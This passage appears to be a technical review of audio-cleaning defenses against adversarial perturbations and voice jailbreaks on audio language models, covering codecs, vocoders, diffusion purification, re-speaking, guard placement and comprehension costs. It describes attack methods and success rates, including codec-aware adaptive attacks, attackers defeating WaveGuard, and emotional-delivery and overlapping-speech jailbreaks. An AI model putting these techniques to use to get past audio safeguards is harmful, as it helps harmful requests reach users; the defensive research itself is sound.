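DAC and Mimi are also neural codecs, and all three removed most of the extra errors. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper less, and wav2vec 2.0 made more errors with them than under the attack alone. The low bitrates explain much of this difference. MP3 ran at 8 kilobits a second and the others at about 4.5, far below what most calls use. Neural codecs can rebuild clear speech at such low bitrates, while MP3 and Opus lose much of it.

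Random noise with the same size limit barely changed the error rates, so the recognizers were reacting to the optimized pattern and not to noise in general. A medium number of codebooks often gave the fewest errors, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack.

That result held only when the attacker ignored the codec, so it suggests an easy way to choose a codec setting only for that case. Prescott and colleagues also tried two attacks that took the codec into account. Residual quantization blocks an attacker's normal calculation of which way to nudge each sample, because a tiny change usually leaves the chosen codebook entry the same and so has no effect.

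A standard workaround runs the real codec to get the result but calculates improvements to the perturbation as if the codec passed sound through unchanged. Whisper's error rate on speech that had gone through EnCodec was only 7.1% under this attack, even with a perturbation limit of 0.005, five times the limit in the table. This result is suspicious because the attacker had more knowledge and a louder perturbation but did less damage. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack had made little progress toward its own goal, so the low error rate mostly reflected a weak attack.

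The second method replaces the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted average of all of them:

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\|r-e_l\|^2/\tau)}$$

Nearer entries $e_j$ get larger weights. A small change in the sound then causes a small change in the average, so the attacker can calculate which changes improve the attack. During the attack, $\tau$ falls from about 1 to 0.1, which brings the average closer to the single nearest entry. The final test uses the ordinary codec.

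This attack caused many more errors, especially with a small or medium number of codebooks, and largely erased the advantage of the medium settings. A defender who had chosen a codec setting based on the simpler tests would have overestimated its protection against this attack. Roh and colleagues go further and build perturbations inside a codec's representation, so that compression preserves them.

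The experiment used audiobook recordings and counted transcription errors, so it doesn't measure how often a voice model would refuse. But the same caution applies to the EnCodec results on "Hey Qwen", because that attack wasn't designed to account for the codec either.

### Vocoders that work from a spectrogram

A speech-synthesis vocoder generates a waveform to match a mel-spectrogram. The spectrogram leaves out phase, the exact timing of the waves within each frequency band, so the vocoder has to fill in a plausible phase. The new waveform can therefore differ from the original sample by sample even if the two sound the same.

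A vocoder that rebuilds audio from a mel-spectrogram discards the original phase and so changes the exact sample values. This may not stop a perturbation aimed at a model such as Qwen3.5-Omni, which computes its own mel-spectrogram from the waveform and never receives the phase. Any perturbation that works on such a model must change the mel-spectrogram, and a vocoder working from a similar spectrogram will tend to reproduce that change.

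Any protection would have to come from the vocoder's errors in reproducing its input. Developers usually train vocoders on clean speech, so they may make an unusual pattern more like speech. How much this weakens an attack depends on the vocoder, and there is no reason to expect the same protection from one that copies its input very accurately. Roh and colleagues describe WaveGuard, a defense for speech recognizers that uses a vocoder to detect attacks instead of cleaning the audio.

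Some older vocoders split a voice into its pitch over time, its resonances and its breathiness, which could make them more effective against ordinary edits. A normalizer could replace the pitch track with a standard one before rebuilding the sound. This would undo Cheng and colleagues' stepped pitch edits, which a single shift of the whole clip can't correct. It would also remove the rise at the end of a question, and any pitch-tracking errors would carry over into the new voice. The speaking rate would stay the same unless the software also changed the timing.

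### Diffusion-based purification

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which first adds a little random noise to the recording and then uses a generative network to remove it. The network is a diffusion model. Its developers train it to turn noisy audio into clean audio through many small steps, and AudioPure runs only the last few of them. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), which re-examines the method for systems that identify speakers, gives the noising stage as

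$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the recording, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 and the attacker's perturbation is 40 decibels quieter, at 0.001. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.9999$, the added noise has an amplitude of 0.01, ten times the perturbation and a tenth of the speech. The network can still recover the words, but the noise masks the perturbation, so the clean version it produces should depend much less on the perturbation.

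Olivier and Raj's defense also added noise and then removed it, but with an older method, a statistical filter. A diffusion model should recover the speech better because it has learned what speech sounds like. Given a fast or high-pitched voice, though, it would most likely return a clean recording of the same voice, because such voices are also normal speech and the added noise leaves the timing and strong harmonics in place. Adding far more noise would force the model to generate more of the voice itself, and it might change the words too.

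Background noise is a more promising target because the network can remove the attacker's steady hiss along with its own hiss. Crowd noise would be harder to remove because it contains speech, which is a problem for any enhancer that keeps speech.

The published tests mostly cover tasks other than jailbreak defense. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) explains that AudioPure handled single-word commands and that a later method, WavePurifier, extended the approach to longer utterances. It also warns that a purifier made for speech recognition may not suit another task. Such a purifier is designed to recover intelligible words, and it can erase the faint traces that a fake-voice detector needs. Keeping the words is the right priority for jailbreak defense, but nobody has established that a model that understands the purified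 words will also refuse the request. Most of these methods also process every input with the same strength, including unedited speech.

### Speaking the request in another voice

Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking while keeping the words and, usually, the timing. If an attacker has raised the pitch of a voice, conversion would move it into the target speaker's normal range. But a sped-up request would usually stay fast, and if the converter copies the original intonation, much of any panic or anger in the voice would remain.

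There is some indirect evidence that voice conversion can destroy hidden signals. Prescott and colleagues cite a finding by Özer and colleagues that it can disrupt neural audio watermarks while keeping the words intact. Watermarks resemble optimized perturbations in that both are faint signals a network can detect. But voice conversion can also be used in attacks. The celebrity imitations in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark came from a voice converter. Feng and colleagues note in their survey that certain accents made the SALMONN models notably less robust, so a defender who chooses the wrong target voice could weaken a model's refusals.

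Transcribing a request and speaking it again removes far more. A recognizer $T$ turns the recording into text, and a synthesizer $S$ reads the text aloud in one voice at one speed. As in a chained voice assistant, an edit that leaves the transcript unchanged has no effect:

$$S(T(e(x)))=S(T(x)).$$

The equality is exact if the synthesizer always produces the same audio from the same text. No other method in this section comes close to exact equality for speed and pitch edits.

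This would be particularly useful against an attacker who tries many edited copies. Whisper averaged a 2% word error rate on Feng and colleagues' edited clips. At that rate, if errors are independent, it would transcribe a 15-word request correctly with probability $0.98^{15}$, or about 74%. About fifteen of twenty edited copies would then turn into the same recording, leaving the attacker with around five variations that differ by a wrong or missing word. Real errors tend to cluster in a few bad clips, so there might be fewer variations.

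As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of re-speaking or voice conversion as a defense against audio jailbreaks. However, Qian and Li measured most of what such a test would compare, because they gave Qwen2-Audio the same 95 requests with different combinations of wording and delivery:

| Wording | Delivery | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Text only | 4 |
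| Neutral | Neutral voice | 4 |
| Neutral | Emotional voice | 44 |
| Emotional | Neutral voice | 11 |
| Emotional | Emotional voice | 48 |

The 44 successes are requests that worked in at least one of six deliveries. Re-speaking would turn all six into the same neutral recording, so perfect re-speaking should cut the count to about 4. With emotional wording, the count should fall from 48 to about 11. The difference between 11 and 4 comes from the words, which re-speaking is supposed to preserve.

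Other models showed a similar pattern. The six deliveries together succeeded on 21.2% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% to SALMONN, while plain text and neutral speech succeeded on at most 3.4% and 7.2%. These large differences make re-speaking look more promising than anything else in this section for attacks that change only the delivery.

A real system would probably do worse, because it has to work from a transcript. Qian and Li synthesized the neutral speech from the correct text, and they had excluded three requests because a transcript differed from the text by 5% or more. The choice of voice may also matter. Their neutral recordings used a female synthetic voice, while a male voice with a low, commanding delivery got harmful answers to 29 requests. Voice and style changed together, so the cause is unclear. A designer would still need to test the replacement voice on the model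 before relying on it.

Re-speaking alone would not undo the language changes in the most successful attack that Feng and colleagues tested. If the recognizer also translated everything into English, all the versions would end up close to the plain synthetic English requests, which succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the attack. But honest users would be much worse off, since the model would no longer receive the language they had spoken, and translation can introduce errors.

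Rebuilding the audio does not affect a jailbreak that depends on its wording. Fictional framing succeeded on 37.6% of requests in the same tests, and a synthesizer would keep the words of the story intact.

For plain requests, it may make little difference whether the system speaks the transcript again or gives the model the text, as the equal counts of 4 suggest. For long written-style jailbreaks, speech may be safer. Chen, Song and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 42.7% of the time on text models but only 9.1% on models that take speech directly. They attribute part of the gap to length. Some audio encoders accept only 30 seconds of sound, while the spoken version of one well-known role-play prompt lasted 56 seconds on average. A transcript would let the whole prompt through. That protection comes only from the encoder's limit, so it would disappear in a model that accepts longer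 recordings.

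## Which component should hear the cleaned audio

A voice product with a normalizer has two versions of every request, the original recording $x$ and the cleaned copy $N(x)$. Its designer has to decide which components receive which version. There are three basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | A harmful request succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Cleaned audio for everything | the guard passes $N(x)$ and the model answers $N(x)$ |
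| Cleaned audio for the guard only | the guard passes $N(x)$ and the model answers $x$ |
| Comparison | the system's readings of $x$ and $N(x)$ agree and the model answers $x$ |

### Cleaned audio for everything

If the guard and the model both receive the cleaned copy, they get the same information. The model can also refuse more reliably, because it no longer receives the edit that weakened its refusals.

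The drawback is that every mistake the normalizer makes affects the answer. A noise suppressor may also remove sounds that show a request is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) is a test set of spoken requests whose words seem harmful on their own but are harmless given the background sound. For example, someone might ask how to kill "this thing" while a smoke alarm goes off in the background. Without the alarm, a guard or a model could reasonably refuse.

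### Cleaned audio for the guard only

Sending the cleaned copy only to the guard protects the quality of the answer. The normalizer can then be much more aggressive, since the guard only needs to identify what the user asked. But the model still receives the attacker's edited recording, so its refusals are no stronger than before, and all the added protection has to come from the guard.

This arrangement can also fail because the guard and the model receive different audio. Whether cleaning helps the guard depends on which part of the recording carries the harmful request. In the SPIRIT experiments, the speaker asked for something harmful in ordinary words, and the perturbation only weakened the model's refusal. Cleaning should leave those words intact for the guard. In the "Hey Qwen" experiment, the optimized noise itself produced the output. EnCodec at 12 kilobits per second stopped that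 attack completely when the model received the compressed audio. If only the guard had received it, the guard would have had nothing suspicious to find, and the original noise would still have worked on the model.

Overlapping voices create a similar gap. If a noise suppressor keeps only the loudest speaker, the guard may receive one voice while the model receives two. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) tested attacks that spread a harmful request across a mixture, for instance by overlapping speech or pairing harmless text with harmful audio. The attacks succeeded 81.5% of the time on Qwen3-Omni and 66.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With SALMONN-Guard, which examines the audio and text together, the success rate was 11.3%. This suggests that a guard should examine everything the model receives, although the experiment didn't involve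 cleaning.

The simplest fix is to run the guard on both the original and the cleaned audio and block the request if either looks harmful. This requires a second pass and produces more false alarms. If the guard wrongly blocks 5% of harmless recordings in each version, it will block between 5% and almost 10% of them overall, depending on how often it wrongly blocks both versions of the same recording.

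A check can also read the model's internal activations, as Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) propose in *AEGIS*. They studied harmful requests that six audio language models had answered. In the middle layers, a simple classifier could distinguish these requests from harmless ones, yet the probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. AEGIS puts a small classifier in one of those layers. When the classifier's risk score is high, AEGIS switches on extra trained weights in later layers that push the model toward refusing.

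This classifier uses the model's representation of the audio, so both must be working from the same recording. AEGIS cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% when its training excluded the benchmark used for the test. When the training included that benchmark, refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. AEGIS needs access to the model's internals. Liao and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who adapt to it, or report separate results for speed and pitch edits.

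### A transcript as the guard's input

Transcription is the most extreme way to clean audio for a guard, and ordinary edits rarely disrupt it. Feng and colleagues checked a sample of edited clips and found that 95% had a word error rate of 10% or less.

But some risks don't show up in the words. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists a child's voice combined with sexual content, an imitation of a public figure, and sounds such as gunfire. Its guard therefore has one part that checks the waveform for risky voices and sounds, and another that transcribes the speech and classifies the text. A rule can require a match from both parts, for example by blocking sexual content only when the speaker sounds like a child.

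The part that classifies words could receive the normalizer's cleaned copy, but the part that classifies sounds should receive the original. Moving every voice to 150 Hz would remove an important cue that the speaker is a child, and a noise suppressor might remove gunfire.

A transcript guard also inherits the recognizer's mistakes, which may be more common on the content that matters most. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the errors of two versions of Whisper on unsafe synthetic dialogue. Both made noticeably more errors on content about self-harm, and the smaller version sometimes made nearly three times as many as the larger one. Training the guard on realistic recognition errors can reduce their effect. Kang and colleagues did this by converting their training text to speech and back, and their text classifier's accuracy on spoken content rose from 91.7% to 94.8%.

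A guard that reads only the transcript can miss some attacks. Gupta and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a harmful signal need not produce an obviously harmful transcript.

Replacing the audio with a transcript for the model as well can have very uneven effects. Liao and colleagues tested transcription with Whisper as a defense for Qwen2-Audio, though they describe the setup only briefly:

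| Test set | Unsafe answers, original audio | Unsafe answers, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken jailbreak prompts from AJailBench | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Two sets from JALMBench | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| Multi-speaker dialogues from SACRED-Bench | 42.5% | 3.2% |

The AJailBench result is unsurprising, because those prompts depend on their wording and a transcript preserves it. The rate on JALMBench nearly doubled, perhaps because the transcripts made some requests clearer to the model. The large fall on multi-speaker dialogues could come from more refusals or from transcripts that didn't preserve who was speaking. Giving the transcript to a guard while the model receives the audio would avoid the increase on JALMBench, since a guard can only block requests.

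### Comparing the two versions

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) developed the comparison method for speech recognizers in *WaveGuard*. They reasoned that an optimized perturbation makes a recognizer's output unstable, while ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript after a little processing. If $C$ is the recognizer and $g$ the processing step, the system raises an alarm when

$$\frac{\text{edit distance}\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big)}{\text{length of the longer transcript}} > t.$$

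The edit distance is the number of characters that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one transcript into the other. The left side is a character error rate, and the best thresholds $t$ were between 0.26 and 0.48. In one example, an attacked recording gave "hey google" and the processed copy gave "this is no place for you", which is what the speaker said. The second transcript has 24 characters, 14 more than the first, so the character error rate is at least 14/24, or 0.58.

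Comparing the transcripts from before and after processing can reveal an attack even if the processing doesn't recover the original words. Another attack made the recognizer output "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After processing, the transcript was mostly gibberish, but it differed enough from the first one to reveal the attack.

Hussain and colleagues tried five kinds of processing:

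- **Downsampling** to 6,000 samples a second and back.
- **Quantization**, which rounds each sample to one of 64 levels.
- **Filtering**, which weakens very low and high frequencies.
- **Mel reconstruction**, which reduces the audio to a mel-spectrogram with 80 bands and estimates a new waveform from it.
- **Linear predictive coding**, which describes the resonances of the vocal tract with 20 numbers per short window. It then rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through those resonances, rather like a whisper.

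The tests used 100 recordings under several attacks that added optimized perturbations. Targeted attacks were designed to produce a chosen phrase, while a "universal" perturbation was meant to garble any recording. In a further test, a targeted attacker with full knowledge of the defense optimized the perturbation so that the recording would produce the chosen phrase both before and after processing. The percentages below are detection accuracies on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary recordings, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the average peak of the informed attacker's perturbation, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is about 32,768.

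| Processing | Targeted attacks | Universal perturbation | Informed attacker | Peak perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 100% | 88% | 50% | 342 |
| Quantization | 95–99% | 88% | 50% | 215 |
| Filtering | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50% | 92 |
| Mel reconstruction | 100% | 92% | 95.5% | 500 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 86% | 500 |

The informed attacker defeated the three simpler methods. With quantization, the two transcripts of an attacked recording usually agreed more closely than those of ordinary speech.

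Mel reconstruction and linear predictive coding held up better because they rebuild the speech from a description of how it sounds. A perturbation survives only if it changes that description, so it has to be louder. Hussain and colleagues capped the perturbation at 500 in this test. When they raised the cap to 4,000, the attacker defeated both methods with perturbations that peaked at 2,461 and 2,167 on average, compared with 81 for an undefended recognizer.

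They consider this a strong result because such loud perturbations are clearly audible. Audibility matters when an attacker wants to hide a command from a listener, but much less for a jailbreak, where the attacker is usually the user and has nobody to hide the noise from.

This test also included too few ordinary recordings to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Against two of the targeted attacks, all five methods could catch nearly every attacked recording without flagging any of the 100 ordinary ones, but that result is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%. A rate that high would be far too high for a product that receives millions of harmless requests.

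### Recordings that the comparison misses

*Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) describes an attack that WaveGuard mostly missed. The attack strengthens or deletes the parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, without optimizing against any particular recognizer. These changes caused many transcription errors, but WaveGuard's detection score was only between 0.52 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

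WaveGuard also scored only 0.67 on an older targeted attack, although Hussain and colleagues had reported at least 0.99 for the same attack with every kind of processing. The choice of target phrases may explain much of the difference. Hussain and colleagues used phrases unrelated to the original speech, such as "browse to evil dot com". Wu and Rajan used the faulty transcripts their method produced, which shared many words with the original. Even if processing restored the correct sentence, the transcripts from before and after might not differ enough to raise an alarm.

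Both papers measure transcription errors rather than harmful answers. Comparing transcripts also has a more basic weakness against audio jailbreaks, because ordinary edits hardly change the transcript. If a recognizer correctly transcribes both a sped-up request and the slowed-down copy, the character error rate between them is zero and the system doesn't flag the request, even if the speed-up has weakened the model's refusal.

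A system could instead compare the model's responses to both versions and refuse if the model refused either one. A harmful request would succeed only if the model answered both, so editing the audio wouldn't help the attacker if the normalizer worked perfectly. But harmless requests would also have two chances to be refused. If the two decisions were independent, the average benign refusal rate for the models that Feng and colleagues tested would rise from 17.1% to as much as 31%, though the decisions would probably agree most of the time. Neither WaveGuard nor Wu and Rajan's paper tested this version. Activation patching in SPIRIT also uses both copies, but it combines their activations inside the model instead of comparing responses.

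### An audio guard against edited speech

The best evidence on how edits affect a guard comes from Feng and colleagues' tests of VoiceShield, which Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*. Instead of using the transcript, VoiceShield passes the audio through Whisper's encoder, averages the resulting vectors over the whole clip and uses a small network to classify the average as safe or malicious. In its developers' test, it caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones.

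Feng and colleagues put it in front of ten open models, and separately tested a cautionary system prompt. The first six rows show average attack success rates:

| Request | No defense | VoiceShield | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Plainly spoken jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
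| Best of 20 acoustic variations | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 signal edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the plainly spoken jailbreak prompts but did little against acoustic variations or signal edits. The guard also missed most of the plain harmful requests that the models were willing to answer, so a large part of the problem existed before anyone changed the audio.

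This is probably because the guard's developers trained it to recognize attacks on voice systems, such as telling an assistant to ignore its instructions or reveal a password. The plainly spoken jailbreak prompts use similar language, but an ordinary harmful question may not. Averaging over the clip may also dilute a harmful request that sits among harmless tasks.

Language is another likely cause. Ranjan and colleagues trained the guard only on English and say it will not work reliably in other languages. Most of the acoustic variations were in other languages, and cleaning the audio would not change the language spoken.

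The harmless requests also differed. VoiceShield's developers used everyday commands such as setting a timer, while Feng and colleagues used requests that often mention sensitive topics. The guard blocked about 16% of the harmless requests that the models in Feng and colleagues' test would otherwise have answered.

The cautionary prompt worked much better against altered audio, and it acts on the model itself, so no second component could receive a different recording. How much it increased refusals of harmless requests depended heavily on the model. On MiDashengLM, it cut the success rate of signal edits from 37% to 7% and raised harmless refusals from 5% to 14%. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the attack success rate from 62% to 1% but raised harmless refusals from 6% to 53%.

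Other tests of cautionary prompts have been less encouraging. When Liao and colleagues tried a different prompt on Qwen2-Audio, unsafe answers fell on two benchmarks but rose from 16.7% to 27.0% on JALMBench. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) added translated examples of good refusals to the prompt. Attack success fell by 14 percentage points in German and 12.5 in Italian on one model, MERaLiON, but did not fall consistently on another, MiniCPM.

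### A normalizer in front of the guard

Feng and colleagues did not test VoiceShield with a normalizer in front of it, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the result for signal edits. When an attacker tries 20 versions of a request, the guard has 20 chances to make a mistake. A perfect normalizer would give the guard the same recording every time, so it would either block all 20 versions or pass them all.

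On plain requests, the guard let through 4.4/7.1, or 62%, of the harmful requests that the models answered. Suppose it would let through the same share of the requests that succeed only after editing. Sending perfectly cleaned audio to the guard alone would then give an attack success rate of about

$$22.3\% \times 0.62 \approx 14\%,$$

compared with 18.9% for the guard without a normalizer. Sending the cleaned audio to the model as well would bring the rate down to 4.4%, the same as for plain speech with the guard. Most of the benefit would therefore come from cleaning what the model receives.

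A real test would need to run both arrangements on the same edited clips. It should also count how often the guard blocks a plain request but passes an edited version of it, because those are the only mistakes a normalizer in front of the guard could correct. If they are rare, training the guard on a wider range of harmful requests would help more than cleaning the audio. The test would also need to include harmless speech, because VoiceShield was trained on studio recordings and might mistake cleaning artifacts for signs of an attack.

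## What cleaning costs in comprehension and delay

A normalizer that makes ordinary speech harder to understand or delays the answer mostly affects people who never edited their audio.

### Recognition after denoising

*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cleaning audio makes it easier to transcribe. The researchers used 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, mostly in English, acted out by employees of EkaCare, an Indian health software company. They added hospital background noise, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or Gaussian noise, each at three levels, which made ten conditions including the original recordings. Four speech recognizers transcribed every version twice, before and after the neural enhancer MetricGAN+ processed it.

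MetricGAN+ was trained to score well on measures of how speech sounds to people, a different goal from making speech easy to transcribe. Chondhekar and colleagues counted errors with a version of word error rate that treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

Enhancement increased errors in all 40 combinations of recognizer and condition. The table gives error rates in percent before and after enhancement, at the loudest level of each kind of noise.

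| Recognizer | Background noise | Short bursts | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 → 25.8 | 8.0 → 17.7 | 16.2 → 51.1 |
| Parakeet | 10.9 → 16.8 | 10.1 → 13.3 | 15.6 → 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 → 12.3 | 6.4 → 9.5 | 11.2 → 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 → 9.2 | 3.5 → 6.9 | 7.7 → 22.5 |

The worst increase was 46.57 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash under strong Gaussian noise. The paper reports a mean increase of 7.83 points and a median of 3.32, so a few very bad results pull up the mean. The mean seems to leave out the recordings with no added noise, because the paper's averages for each kind of noise give 7.83 for the 36 noisy combinations and about 7.25 for all 40.

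The most important result for a normalizer may be that the error rate rose even on recordings with no added noise, by 1.32 to 3.19 points, or 2.06 on average. For 15-word requests, the average increase means about one extra wrong word in every three requests.

Chondhekar and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that modern recognizers have learned to handle noise from huge amounts of real-world audio, so enhancement helps them little and may remove cues they use. The second is that enhancement may leave artifacts, such as smeared frequencies and small breaks in time, that people hardly notice but that were absent from the recognizers' training data. The recognizers' robustness could explain why there was little to gain, but only lost cues or artifacts could explain why Gemini's error rate rose fivefold, and the experiment doesn't show which of those two was responsible.

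These results cover only one enhancer, MetricGAN+, which may be unusually bad with Gaussian noise, as Olivier and Raj suspected of SEGAN. Chondhekar and colleagues also added all the noise artificially, never made it louder than the speech, and used only Indian English on medical topics. They advise against putting MetricGAN+ in front of a recognizer by default, but they don't claim that enhancement always hurts.

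A second enhancer did similar damage. Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, tested the small version of SAM-Audio, a model that extracts the sound described in a text prompt. They used it to isolate speech before transcribing it with five sizes of Whisper. For 72% of the noisy English clips, the separated audio was closer to the clean reference than the noisy audio was. But every size of Whisper made more transcription errors on the separated audio, in both English and Bengali.

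Six of those ten comparisons are not very informative, because Whisper's word error rate was already above 100% on the untouched audio. One of the six is the largest Whisper model on English, which had a rate of 119%, while the smaller base version had a rate of 10.5% on the same clips. The 119% looks more like a fault in the setup than a limit of the model. In the other four comparisons, cleaning raised the error rate by 9 to 12 percentage points. For example, the base version's rate on English went from 10.5% to 21.7%.

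### Enhancers that help

Some enhancers do improve recognition. In *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement*, Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić (2025) trained a generative model that turns a noisy spectrogram into a clean one in small steps. They chose the model's size based on transcription errors, and the version they picked did not have the best sound quality. On speech with noise and room echo, it cut the word error rate of their main recognizer from 25.9% to 15.4%. It also helped two versions of Parakeet, which belong to the same family as a recognizer that MetricGAN+ made worse.

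Their recordings were much noisier than the medical ones, with noise ranging from 5 decibels louder than the speech to 20 decibels quieter, compared with 10 to 50 decibels quieter in the medical recordings. The benefit shrank as the noise decreased. Errors fell by about half when speech was 0 to 5 decibels louder than the noise, by about 27% when it was 10 to 15 decibels louder, and by only 2.5% when it was 20 decibels louder. A conventional enhancer built on the same network increased errors when there was little noise.

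That is discouraging for a defense against noise edits, because the noise that weakened refusals in Cheng and colleagues' tests was probably 30 decibels quieter than the speech. At that level, a good enhancer can barely improve the audio, and a bad one still makes it worse.

The kind of error also changed, which the average doesn't show. After enhancement, the recognizer skipped fewer words (5.1%, down from 20.4%) but got more of them wrong (9.7%, up from 5.2%). A guard that reads a transcript with a gap still has the user's own words on either side, but a wrong word may lead it to judge a request that nobody made. Generative enhancers can also produce speech-like sounds in very noisy stretches, although Nasretdinov and colleagues reduced this by choosing a less random sampling method.

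The type of recognizer matters too. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) tested enhancers in front of a recognizer that works on discrete sound units. One enhancer, TF-GridNet, consistently reduced the recognizer's errors, while another, Conv-TasNet, sometimes increased them.

Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Then Listen*, tested enhancement on audio language models. They separate speech from other sounds and then mix half of the original recording back in, which covers up some of the separator's artifacts. If the speech is $s$, the noise is $n$ and the separation is perfect, the model receives

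$$0.5\,s + 0.5\,(s+n) = s + 0.5\,n.$$

Cleaning leaves the noise at half its amplitude, so even a perfect separator improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 6 decibels. When the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speech, cleaning cut the word error rate from 27.5% to 25.4% on Audio Flamingo 3 and from 20.4% to 18.6% on Qwen3-Omni. When the noise was 10 decibels quieter, both models already got more than 97% of words right, and cleaning made almost no difference. Yin and colleagues tried other separators on Audio Flamingo 3. SE-Mamba, made for speech enhancement, did better than their own separator at every noise level, while SAM-Audio mostly raised the error rate, as it did for Whisper.

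Mixing the original audio back in would suit a designer who mainly wants to avoid harming ordinary users, but it weakens the defense because it also restores half of the attacker's noise.

Another option is to correct the features that the model computes from the waveform, rather than the waveform itself. Yang and Chang (2026), in *Latent-Level Enhancement with Flow Matching for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a small module to move a recognizer's internal features toward those of clean speech. The module consistently lowered word error rates, whether or not an ordinary enhancer processed the audio first, and the recognizer didn't need retraining. Nobody has shown that the module affects refusals.

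### Music, other sounds and tone of voice

Word error rate measures only the words in a recording. To test some of what it misses, *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked three audio language models 300 multiple-choice questions each about speech, music and everyday sounds. It scored each model against its own answers to the clean recordings. The table shows the average scores across the three models after each of four denoisers was run on audio that was already clean. A score of 100% means the denoiser did no harm.

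| Denoiser | Speech | Music | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Wavelet filter | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| SEGAN | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| DFL, another neural method | 92% | 83% | 81% |

The losses were largest for sounds other than speech, as one would expect from tools designed mainly to preserve speech. But 5% to 9% of the answers about speech were also lost, even though the recordings needed no cleaning.

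The denoisers weren't much use on noisy recordings either. On music questions with noise 10 decibels louder than the music, the paper's scores without denoising appear to be 84%, 76% and 82% for the three models, and no denoiser improved on them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues got better results by subtracting typical noise patterns from the encoder's activations, which preserved at least 96% of answers on clean audio. Their method needs recordings of the noise alone, which a defender won't have for an edit the attacker has just invented.

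A product could try to clean audio only when the user isn't asking about background sounds. Yin and colleagues do this with a router, a language model that uses the user's instruction to select whether to keep the speech, the other sounds or both. On questions about non-speech sounds, ChatGPT 5.2 made the right selection 47.7% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-8B never did, because it always selected both. That error keeps the sounds the user asked about, but it also leaves the audio uncleaned. Their router received written instructions. In a spoken request, the instruction and the background sounds are in the same recording, so the system would have to transcribe the request before the router could select what to keep.

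Tone of voice is harder to score, and none of these experiments measured the loss of emotion, emphasis or speaker identity. How much a normalizer removes depends on the method. When a user tells an assistant "I said *fifteen* minutes," the stress on "fifteen" marks a correction, which a listener hears through higher pitch, a longer syllable and greater loudness. A noise suppressor would mostly preserve these cues. A normalizer that flattens the pitch track removes the first, and re-speaking the transcript removes all three. Re-speaking also gives everyone in a household the same voice, so an assistant could no longer use the voice to identify whose calendar to open.

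Some voice products use the speaker's tone. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*, a guide to using Google's voice models, lists an optional "affective dialog" setting for responding to the user's tone. It is off by default and doesn't work on Gemini 3.1 models. A developer who turned it on and also standardized every voice would remove the information the setting needs.

### Speakers who bear more of the cost

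Speech recognition already works worse for some people. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on speech from people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. The best system had a word error rate of 13.4%. Qwen3-Omni had 13.8%, compared with 2.2% on the clean speech in Yin and colleagues' tests. The recordings differ, so this sixfold gap is only a rough comparison. Errors rose sharply with the severity of the dysarthria, most of all for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

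Cleaning seems to help people with the most severe speech difficulties the least. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that enhancement can help Whisper recognize dysarthric words if the model hasn't been adapted to such speech. After researchers retrained Whisper on dysarthric speech, enhancement generally brought no further gain, and the original recordings gave the fewest errors for the most severely affected speakers. Moure and colleagues got a much larger benefit from adapting the model, which cut one system's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.

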